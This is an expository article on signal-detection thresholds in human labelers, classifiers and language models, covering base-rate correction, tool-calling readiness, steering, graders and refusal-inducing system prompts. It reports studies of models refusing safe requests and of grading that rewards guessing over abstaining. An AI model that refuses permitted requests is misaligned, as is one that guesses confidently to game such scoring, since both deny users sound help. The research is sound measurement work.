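A change of threshold explains much of the difference in one group's behaviour under two base rates. Doctors who diagnose a disease more often than their colleagues might likewise differ from them only in having a lower threshold for flagging it. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu tested this explanation in 2022 on more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, in a study summarised by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

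Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, they would all lie on one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. The radiologists who diagnosed more must therefore have been worse at telling who had pneumonia. This inference depends on radiologists seeing similar patients, so the study compared radiologists whose patients were assigned to them more or less at random.

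A judge who flags more cases can still miss more of the positives. In a hypothetical example where a tenth of the cases are positive, Judge B, with a d' of 2, flags 37% of all cases and misses 7% of the positives. A weaker judge, with a d' of 1 and a c of −0.7, flags 61% of all cases and misses 12% of the positives. Someone who compared only how often they flagged cases would think the weaker judge was safer.

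The weaker judge may still have a good reason for the lower threshold, because weaker evidence calls for a more liberal criterion when misses are serious. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu explain the radiologists' behaviour this way. If they are right, a guideline that made all radiologists flag the same share of patients would make the less skilled ones miss even more pneumonia, while training would reduce both their misses and their false alarms.

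### From people's labels to a trained network

Developers often train image classifiers on labels from many non-expert people, so the classifiers can learn a threshold that those people share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) followed this process from individual judgements to trained networks in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using the same kind of blood-cell task.

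Epping and colleagues first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew what share of the cells were blasts but received no feedback during the main task. As blasts became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. Epping and colleagues then simulated majority votes by drawing seven people's answers for each image. Voting usually reduced both kinds of error, but it increased misses when only 10% of the cells were blasts.

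The reason is that a vote strengthens whatever answer most people give. If each of three people recognises a blast with probability p, independently of the others, the majority recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is less than p whenever p is below one half. With seven people and a miss rate of 51.1%, the same reasoning gives a majority miss rate of about 52%, so if all blasts are equally hard to identify, the loss is small. Voting still reduced false alarms, and 90% of the cells were healthy, so the crowd may well have made fewer total errors than a single student, even though it found fewer of the cancerous cells.

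Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and gave feedback only on those. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some users and 50% for others. Half the groups answered yes or no, and the other half gave a probability with a slider.

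Balanced feedback made the two error rates on the unlabelled images much more equal. Misses fell and false alarms rose, both for individuals and for groups of nine. Part of this change may have come from seeing blasts more often, as well as from what people learned from the feedback. A third of all images were feedback images, so making half of those positive raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%.

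The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards. If p is the probability someone gives, the corrected value f satisfies

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here β moves all the answers up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. Epping and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the feedback images, first for each person and then for the averages of nine people's corrected answers. The table shows the results for users whose feedback contained 20% blasts, counting any probability above 50% as a flag.

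| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers | 28% | Under about 3% |
| One person's corrected probability | 58% | About 3% |
| Average of nine corrected probabilities | About 55% | Under about 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's answers separately increased the number of misses. When only a fifth of cells are blasts, the corrected probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50%, so fewer cells pass the cut-off. Averaging the corrected answers does not solve the problem. If nine people each see some sign of a blast and each say 40%, their combined evidence may justify a probability far above 40%, but the average is still 40%. In one example set, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

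The second correction moved many of these averages above 50% without changing how the images ranked, so it worked like a lower threshold. The low error rates also required better evidence than one person could provide. The rates in the table give a d' of about 1.5 for one uncorrected person and 3.2 for the fully corrected crowd. However, the false-alarm figures come from only 150 different healthy cells, because the researchers rotated each one to make four images.

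Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images against the experts' answers. The networks largely reproduced the errors in their labels. Those trained on yes-or-no answers from the group with 20% blasts in its feedback missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Networks trained on the fully corrected labels had the lowest miss rate in that group, while balanced feedback again gave a more even mix of errors. A developer who tested such a network only against labels from the same crowd would overlook many of its misses, because those cells would be labeled healthy too.

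## What sets a machine's threshold

Once developers have trained a scoring classifier and picked its cut-off, it treats a given case the same way whether positives are common or rare. Its recall and false-alarm rate therefore stay the same, provided that the positive and negative cases still look as they did before. People, however, change how readily they flag cases when positives become rarer, often without meaning to.

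### Training data, loss and cut-off

A classifier learns how common positives are along with what they look like. If a tenth of its training cases were positive, it gives a case with no telling features a score of about 10%. (If reluctant annotators labelled those cases, it learns too low a figure, like the blood-cell networks described earlier.)

The scores also depend on the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. The most common one, log loss, is lowest when the scores match real frequencies. Developers who worry about misses can give more weight to mistakes on positive cases. If those mistakes count nine times as much, the classifier's odds are about nine times too high, and a case with a 10% chance of being positive gets a score of about 50%.

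The cut-off then turns scores into answers. With a cut-off of 50%, the weighted classifier flags the same cases as an unweighted one with a cut-off of 10%. Either weighting the classifier or lowering the cut-off suits a task in which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A team that did both would flag any case with more than about a 1.2% chance of being positive, which makes sense only if a miss is 81 times as bad.

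### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank whose model sorts customers' messages and passes one to a human whenever it is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after a service outage the share rises to four in ten.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model only decides whether a message is a complaint. Elkan's correction, given earlier for a classifier trained on a balanced set, has a general form that is simplest in odds:

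corrected odds = classifier's odds × (new odds of a positive / training odds of a positive)

The odds of a complaint have risen from 1:9 to 4:6, so the correction is to multiply each message's odds by 6. A message scored at 60% has odds of 1.5:1, which become 9:1, or 90%, so the bank no longer needs a human to check it. A message scored at 5% has odds of 1:19, which become 6:19, or 24%. The uncorrected model gives this message a 95% probability of not being a complaint and handles it alone, but the corrected probability is only 76%, so the model should pass it to a human.

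Leaving the scores uncorrected can cause many more errors. For example, suppose a classifier has a d' of 2 and a threshold that minimises errors when a tenth of messages are complaints. After the outage, when 400 of every 1,000 messages are complaints, it misses 216 of them and raises 11 false alarms. With the correction, it misses 85 and raises 69 false alarms. Lowering the threshold by the right amount would have the same effect, and neither remedy requires retraining.

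The bank may not know the new share of complaints, but it can estimate the share from the scores. It starts with the old share as its estimate, corrects every score to match, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This works well only if the scores were accurate at the old base rate.

A general-purpose model not trained for the task has no training base rate to correct from. Iqbal and colleagues instead used the average probability that the model gives each answer on a sample of unlabelled cases. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. When the mix of cases changed, the correction narrowed the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial news sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on three other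 datasets.

Those gains are small because Jev's confidence was already off by about 10 points on financial news and 28 on hate speech before the mix changed. Recalibrating the model on labelled examples helped far more. A wrong base rate is therefore only one reason an off-the-shelf model may need a different cut-off, and it was seldom the main one in these tests.

### Two models with the same score and opposite habits

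No one chooses a prompted language model's cut-off. The model's training, along with its instructions and sampling settings, determines how much evidence it takes for the model to answer "yes".

The threshold can differ greatly between models of similar ability. Dong and colleagues tested open models on When2Call, a set of requests in which a model must call a software tool, ask for more information, answer directly or admit that it can't answer. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. In a sample where half the requests needed the tool, gemma-2-9b called it for 24% of them. Given its balanced accuracy, this implies that it called the tool for roughly 40% of the requests that needed it and 10% of those that didn't.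 A developer who saw only the accuracy scores wouldn't know that one model should call the tool more often and the other less.

Dong and colleagues used their fixed scale, which runs from −3 to +3, to see which habit is more common. A neutral model would switch from "no" to "yes" at zero. They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and could locate the switching point well in 21. Eighteen of these were conservative when "yes" meant acting.

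No model accepted the most helpful actions reliably more often than slightly helpful ones, so the models did not quite behave like a judge who waits for stronger evidence. Such a judge should say yes more often as the evidence grows. The typical model accepted about half of the helpful actions, however much they helped. The questions convey the size of an action's effect only through adverbs such as "slightly" and "dangerously" and through the choice of tool, so the models may not have detected it. In nine of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so the switching point is only where a fitted curve would have crossed it. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and order of the switching points, not their exact size.

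Within the test, a model's readiness to act seems to extend across different kinds of action. Models that accepted more harmful actions also accepted more needless ones, with a correlation of 0.88. Size alone doesn't determine this readiness. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters, but one had a threshold of +2.18 and the other −1.10. The difference most likely comes from their training.

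### A preference for one answer

Some of a model's reluctance to act is only a preference for the word "no", which Dong and colleagues measured by also asking the question in reverse. If t is the model's threshold on the evidence and b is its preference for "no", the model switches its answer at t + b on the original question and at t − b on the reversed one. A model that switches at +4 on the original and −3 on the reversed question has a t of 0.5 and a b of 3.5, so it is almost neutral about acting but has a strong bias toward answering "no".

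Three models from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B fit this description. Their preference for "no" measured 3 to 4 points on the scale, while their thresholds on the evidence were within a point of zero. Rewording the question would help these models more than telling them to require less evidence. Such a preference can't explain every conservative model, because Jev was also conservative and it returns a probability, so it has no answer word to prefer.

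Such preferences are widespread. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that nearly 21,000 people had also completed. It mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposite ones such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with one kind tended to agree less with the other, and the correlation between their average answers to the two kinds was −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other too, with a correlation of +0.68. Five models gave the same number for every statement.

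Across the five personality traits, a general leaning towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The leaning was weaker but still present in the proprietary models, which were the most capable in the study. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so training that rewards agreeable answers can't be the whole explanation, since it should have pushed all the models towards agreement.

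A model that rates how suspicious cases look could lean toward high ratings whatever the question, so a high average doesn't show that it finds the cases suspicious. Asking for some ratings in reverse, such as how innocent a case looks, would show whether it has this leaning.

### Moving the threshold inside the model

If training sets a model's threshold, researchers should be able to change it without changing what the model can tell apart. Dong and colleagues first tried this by steering. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguished its yes answers from its no answers, and added some of that pattern while the model was working. On When2Call, steering made the January 2025 release of Mistral-Small-24B call a tool for 55% of requests, up from 37%. Its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points. Steering was less dependable elsewhere. Of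 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four moved clearly more than they did under comparable control patterns.

Next, they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, a form of distillation that made the change permanent. The table shows the results on new questions from the same test. Sensitivity here, the counterpart of d', is how steeply the share of yes answers rises with the score.

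| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

All four models became more ready to act, although the change in Gemma fell just short of significance. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, but for Qwen3-8B and Mistral the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Stronger evidence that sensitivity stayed about the same comes from five other tests, in which the area under the ROC curve hardly changed for any of the models.

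The new readiness to act carried over to every other test that Dong and colleagues tried, including two without yes-or-no answers. Balanced accuracy rose by up to 6 points when a model had been conservative, and usually fell or stayed about the same when it had already been liberal. The worst case was Mistral, which already used a tool nearly every time it should, so greater readiness only added false alarms and lowered its balanced accuracy by about 10 points. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from the intended task to know whether to make a model more or less ready to act.

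Training on correct answers raised the four models' accuracy on the original test by 17 to 24 points and also brought their criteria close to zero. But the better discrimination did not carry over to other tests.

### What assistant training does to a stated base rate

A prompted model can in principle correct for a new base rate if someone states it. Laubrock tested how well six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters do this on the German texts described earlier. Each model came in two versions, a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version further trained as an assistant. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

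Between those two statements, the odds that a text is by an AI rise from 1:4 to 4:1. By the rule used for the bank's messages, an ideal judge would multiply the odds for every text by 16. Laubrock measures the change in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the ideal change is ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

| | Average shift (nats) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 16 |
| Base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
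| Five of the six post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to about 56,000 |
| The sixth, OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount, while most of the post-trained models exceeded it. If one sentence in the prompt makes a model multiply the odds by thousands, that sentence will outweigh almost anything in the text.

These figures overstate how much more weight the post-trained models gave to the base rate, because those models gave more extreme odds in general. Their scores for texts of the same kind also varied more. Measured in standard deviations of that variation, the base models shifted by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained ones by 2.0 to 5.3, a much smaller difference. The shift also depended on the wording. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 nats when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share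 of human texts first, though the two sentences mean the same thing. Stating the base rate is therefore a crude way to adjust such a model, and someone who needs a particular balance of errors has to measure how the sentence changes them.

### Training that turns the evidence round

Assistant training also made the models worse at giving machine-written texts higher "AI" scores than human ones, and no threshold can repair that. Several of them scored human texts higher. Laubrock compared each post-trained model with its base model on identical prompts and found that d' fell by 0.34 on average. In two models whose developers had published intermediate versions, the fall on textbook summaries came in the first stage of assistant training, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. OLMo 2's d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in that stage and then hardly changed.

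To test whether training examples could set the direction, Laubrock retrained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI and AI writing for human. Simple classifiers that Laubrock had trained on three other models' internal activity for news texts made the same reversal on chats, so some features that mark AI authorship in news seem to mark human authorship in chats. Correct labels for one kind of text can therefore teach a model to rank another kind wrongly.

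A pilot study with four commercial models shows that lowering the threshold doesn't help every judge. Two of the models wrote the AI chat messages, but GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. None of the four called more than 16% of the AI messages machine-written, so all of them looked extremely conservative. However, their confidence ratings differed in how well they separated AI messages from human ones. Depending on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more AI messages without wrongly flagging too many human ones. GPT-5.4-mini would do so only 20% to 34% of the time, so a lower threshold would have made it flag mostly human messages.

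### How readily the leading models guess

Current leading models also differ in how much confidence they need before they answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Models may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer.

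| Model | Guessing rate | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, while the Gemini models ran at high effort, the highest setting available for Argon.

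Two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly have the same accuracy, 60%, but can differ in how often the answers they give are right. A model with a guessing rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers and abstains 164 times, so 72% of its answers are right. With a rate of 4%, a model gives 16 wrong answers and abstains 384 times, so 97% of its answers are right.

If answering counts as flagging, and the positive cases are questions that the model can answer correctly, a wrong guess is a false alarm and a miss is a question that the model could have answered but declined. The test can't count misses, because a declined question leaves no answer to grade, so d' and c can't be calculated. A low guessing rate may mean that a model declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, or only that it rarely answers, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September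 2026, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Changes in accuracy can help separate these explanations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. A higher threshold alone can't raise accuracy, because declining more questions can only lose correct answers, so the newer model must also have known more or been better at working out the answers. Accuracy doesn't guarantee caution, however. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, but it still gives a wrong answer instead of declining on most of the questions it doesn't get right.

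Artificial Analysis blames part of the guessing on how developers grade models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right gains by answering when

p > k / (1 + k)

This is another form of the earlier cost rule. If wrong answers carry no penalty, k is 0 and the best policy is to answer everything, however doubtful. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Training a model towards scores that don't penalise wrong answers would teach it to guess, although the firm's figures can't show how much of any one model's guessing comes from this.

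The main score on AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers and feeds into Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to its lower guessing rate. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, guessed more, and Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists the rise from 4% to 11% among the model's drawbacks. Yet Carbon had the highest AA-Omniscience score of any model when it came out, so the most cautious model does not necessarily score highest even when wrong answers are penalised.

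## How prompts change which error dominates

People who use a language model usually can't retrain it, but they can rewrite the prompt. A new prompt may make the model better at distinguishing what it should flag from what it shouldn't, or it may only move the model's threshold for flagging.

### A test for any prompt change

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) describe a quick check that uses recall and the false-alarm rate. If both rise, the prompt has probably lowered the threshold. If recall falls while false alarms rise, the model has become worse at telling the cases apart. By the same logic, higher recall with fewer false alarms means the model has become better at this.

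A prompt can change a judge's discrimination even when recall and the false-alarm rate rise together. If a new prompt raised Judge A's recall from 69% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 31%, d' would fall from 2 to about 1.3. The check should therefore end by calculating d' and c.

An example comes from Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, who had open models look for errors in solutions to mathematical problems. They changed the prompt by adding an earlier exchange, in which the model had checked a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. The instructions and the solution to be checked stayed the same. These are the results for Ministral-3-14B, with flawed solutions as the positive cases:

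| | Original prompt | With the earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| False-alarm rate (FA) | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| c | −1.18 | −1.02 |

Both rates fell, which suggests a higher threshold. The calculations support this, since the criterion rose by 0.16 and d' by only 0.03. If half the solutions were flawed, precision would rise from 58% to 60%, and someone who looked only at precision might think the model had become better at finding errors.

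The change may still be worth keeping. In 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed, it would add 6 misses and prevent about 32 false alarms, so it would help unless a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% were flawed, it would help unless a miss is more than about 100 times as bad.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested three models with five wordings of the instructions. The criterion, c, rose in all 15 combinations, reliably in 13, while d' did not change reliably in any. But changes in d' are harder to detect because its margin of error is twice as wide. The formula for c halves the sum of the two z values, which also halves the effect of chance errors in them. d' rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, so there may have been a small real improvement. The result also applies only to models that respond to such framing, because the researchers had excluded two Gemma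 models that did not. One of those two raised slightly more false alarms after an earlier exchange about checking than after one about something else.

### System prompts and refusals

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with its own priority, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or relying on evidence. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under each prompt. Refusal counts as the positive response, so refusing a safe request is a false alarm, and not refusing an unsafe one is a miss.

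The average criterion (c) was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a lower c with the prompts that stressed refusing. At a d' of 2.4, about the average, a model with a c of 0.302 refuses 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model with a c of 0.553 refuses 74% and 4%.

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the influence of the prompt family with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors. It was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d', though this probably exaggerates the contrast because estimates of d' are noisier. Average d' was 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for those that stressed evidence, a gap of 0.21, not much smaller than the 0.25 gap in c. However, a change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in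 d' requires each to move by only about 0.1. The prompts therefore affected discrimination, but they affected the threshold more, and more consistently. The model mattered far more than the prompt for both measures.

The evidence about leading models is thin. Ten open models received 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe, so each unsafe request changes recall by 12.5 percentage points.

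The scoring also affects c. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as flags, so a model that declined a dangerous request but offered a harmless alternative scored a miss. This makes the models look more reluctant to act on danger than they were. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses without seeing the requests. In a check of 105 responses, a human rater chose the same label for 72.

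### Default rules for uncertain cases

Each family had prompts at three levels of detail. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit ones also specified when it applied, and the most detailed ones added a rule for uncertain cases. The average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, so models refused more readily as prompts became more detailed. Discrimination did not change reliably, with an average d' of 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

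A more likely explanation than models obeying a rule to refuse when in doubt is that the detailed prompts mentioned refusal more often. The vague prompts that stressed answering don't mention it at all, while the most detailed ones in that family include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests. Few of the prompts contained a rule to refuse when in doubt, and even in the family that stressed refusing, the rule for unclear requests was usually to ask a question. Adding detail to a prompt can therefore shift the threshold in a way its author didn't intend.

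### Harsh and lenient graders

Wrong answers are the positive cases for a grader, so a harsh grader, which readily marks answers wrong, is liberal. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 models grade answers to 600 very hard questions, with the correct answer supplied each time. Wrong answers that the graders passed made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one.

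The long prompt made the graders harsher but hardly changed their accuracy. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a grader makes 21 errors in 600, so the change is roughly from 17 misses and 4 false alarms to 11 misses and 10 false alarms. The long prompt contained detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and labelled examples, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the change. Changing the model had a somewhat larger effect than changing the prompt.

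Direct instructions to be harsh or lenient have less predictable effects. In *SLMJury*, instructions to give partial credit led Llama-3.1-8B to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell by about 10%. A strict persona led Phi-4-mini to reject correct solutions, and its accuracy fell by about 12%, but only when it was allowed to reason at length. The best graders' accuracy barely changed under any of six personas. Their thresholds may still have changed, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders changed their mix of errors while their accuracy stayed almost constant.

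Mazaheri and Mazaheri found similar differences between models. A strong instruction to be lenient cut Ministral-3-14B's false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 4, but had no reliable effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A strict instruction raised that model's false-alarm rate by 12 points, and restating the original instructions raised it by 7.

Without an answer key, we can't tell whether a harsher grader is better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton added three lines to a prompt asking a model to be a "harsh but fair" evaluator of other models' explanations. The model's scores fell and spread out more, which Overton considers an improvement. The wider spread could mean that the model got better at telling good explanations from poor ones, or only that it found more fault with explanations of every quality.

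Safety policies are different, because their wording defines what counts as a violation. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of AI agents' behaviour under a strict policy and a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. These changes are not necessarily errors, since behaviour that breaks a strict policy may comply with a lenient one.

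But the same models also changed some verdicts when a rewrite left the policy's meaning unchanged. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. For three of the four models, the most disruptive rewrite moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the start. Half the cases in the main test set were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the collection they came from, so verdicts would probably be more stable on ordinary cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond those expected from rerunning the same prompt.

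### Deciding while also writing

Some prompts ask for both a judgement and a piece of writing, such as a verdict on an essay and a corrected version. Jang and colleagues found that the writing task can change the judgement. They gave models a user's request and preferences the user had previously expressed, and asked which preferences to apply. The positive cases are preferences that suit the request, and a false alarm is applying one that doesn't.

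When the prompt asked only for decisions, Ministral-3-8B applied 87% of the suitable preferences in one test set and 16% of the unsuitable ones. When the prompt also asked for a reply to the user, it applied nearly 100% of the suitable preferences and 81% of the unsuitable ones. Both rates rose, as they would if the model had a lower threshold for applying a preference.

Other results were less clear. In 4 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, recall fell while false alarms rose, which suggests worse discrimination. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison with closely matched prompts. This time they read each model's probabilities directly and calculated a score for every preference:

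score = ln(probability of "apply") − ln(probability of "suppress")

Adding the instruction to write a reply raised the average score in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.2 nats, even before the models had written any of it. For Ministral-3-8B on the test set above, the rise was 3.0 nats, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 21. Asking the models to add the fixed phrase "Task completed." instead had little effect or lowered the score, so a second task alone did not cause the rise. The area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.07 in every combination, usually within the margin of error. But it fell in nine of the 12, so the writing task may also have made discrimination slightly worse.

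A developer who can read a model's probabilities can measure the shift on one set of labelled cases and subtract it from the scores of new ones. With this correction, Ministral-3-8B suppressed 71% of unsuitable preferences in new cases from the same test set, up from 15%. A developer can also ask for the decisions in a separate prompt and then give them to the model when it writes. This cut the score for unwanted preferences in Ministral-3-8B's replies from 8.6 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. But when the models had to infer preferences from earlier conversations, separate prompts helped only slightly or made the replies worse.

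Jang and colleagues expect similar shifts wherever a prompt combines judging with writing. But the direction of the shift may vary. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a study of code review in which asking for explanations and fixes made models wrongly reject correct code more often.

### Temperature

Along with the prompt, developers often adjust a model's temperature, which controls how often it chooses less probable words. The model divides each possible word's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most probable word even more likely and a high one makes the probabilities more equal.

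Changing the temperature does not adjust the threshold of a model that answers only "yes" or "no". If the probability of "yes" is 70% at a temperature of 1, the model always says yes at a temperature near 0 and says yes about 60% of the time at 2. At very high temperatures, the probability of "yes" approaches 50% in every case, whichever answer the model originally favoured. Raising the temperature therefore makes the answers more random and lowers d'.

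Cacioli tested whether temperature acts like a threshold when models write their own answers to factual questions. Three small models each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. As in the earlier measurements, correct answers were the positive cases and each answer's probability was the evidence. In experiments with people, changing the rewards for each answer changes c but not discrimination. If temperature worked the same way, the area under the ROC curve would stay constant.

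The area rose by 0.07 to 0.15 for every model on both sets of questions as temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0. The criterion also rose, so the models became less liberal, although Cacioli's analogy treats high temperatures as liberal. Accuracy fell, and for the base version of Llama 3 8B it dropped from 59% to 34% on one set.

The analogy between temperature and rewards fails because temperature changes the model's answers, and so changes which cases are positive. A person in a reward experiment judges the same tones or pictures whatever the rewards are. At a high temperature, a model produces different answers, more of them wrong, and the probabilities of its right and wrong answers are further apart. The area is larger because of this separation, not because the model knows more.

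Cacioli also tried a system prompt meant to make the models more conservative. In the two models with assistant training, it lowered discrimination (d<sub>a</sub>) by 0.11 to 0.25 and moved the criterion (c) by at most 0.11, in the liberal direction. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts mainly move the threshold may therefore not hold for every task.

### Stated costs, examples and answer order

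The formula for the best threshold includes how bad each error is, so a user could tell a model this, just as they can state a base rate. None of the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth list does this. The nearest test comes from Mazaheri and Mazaheri, who told models that they would have to repair each solution straight after checking it. In one version, the repair was necessary only if the model reported an error, so a false alarm would create extra work. Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was about 3 points higher in this version than when it had to make the repair anyway, whereas someone trying to avoid work would raise fewer false alarms. Statements about future repairs also lowered the two Qwen models' d' whenever they reliably changed it. A stated consequence may therefore not affect a model as a penalty would affect a person.

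Labelled examples have a better record of improving discrimination than instructions to be careful. In Laubrock's experiments, described earlier, adding 16 examples reliably raised d' on chat messages in most conditions. Examples can show a model which features go with which answer, while an instruction to be careful adds no information about the cases. Correcting a contradictory definition, as Tai and Li did with their codebook, can also improve discrimination as well as move the threshold.

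Answer order can matter too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier work in which models choosing the better of two answers were biased by the answers' positions. This doesn't show how the order of "yes" and "no" affects a single verdict, but running a prompt once with each order is an easy way to find out.

### How to test a new prompt

These studies suggest a procedure for comparing an old prompt with a new one.

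1. Collect labelled positive and negative cases that played no part in writing either prompt. For a judge like Judge A, tested on 100 of each, a difference between prompts would have to exceed about 0.65 in d' or 0.32 in c to stand out from chance. With 1,000 of each, the figures are about 0.2 and 0.1. Using the same cases for both prompts usually makes smaller differences detectable.
2. Run the old prompt several times without changing it. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times to see how many verdicts changed anyway, and counted only changes beyond that level as effects of a rewrite.
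3. Write several versions of each prompt that mean the same thing. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found more than once that their planned wording gave unrepresentative results. If versions of the same prompt differ from one another as much as the new prompt differs from the old, the result says little about the intended change.
4. Calculate recall, the false-alarm rate, d' and c for every version, with 0.5 added to each outcome count. Check clear and ambiguous cases separately, because a harmless rewording shouldn't change verdicts on clear ones.
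5. If only c has changed, use the base rate and the costs of the two errors to decide whether the new threshold is better.
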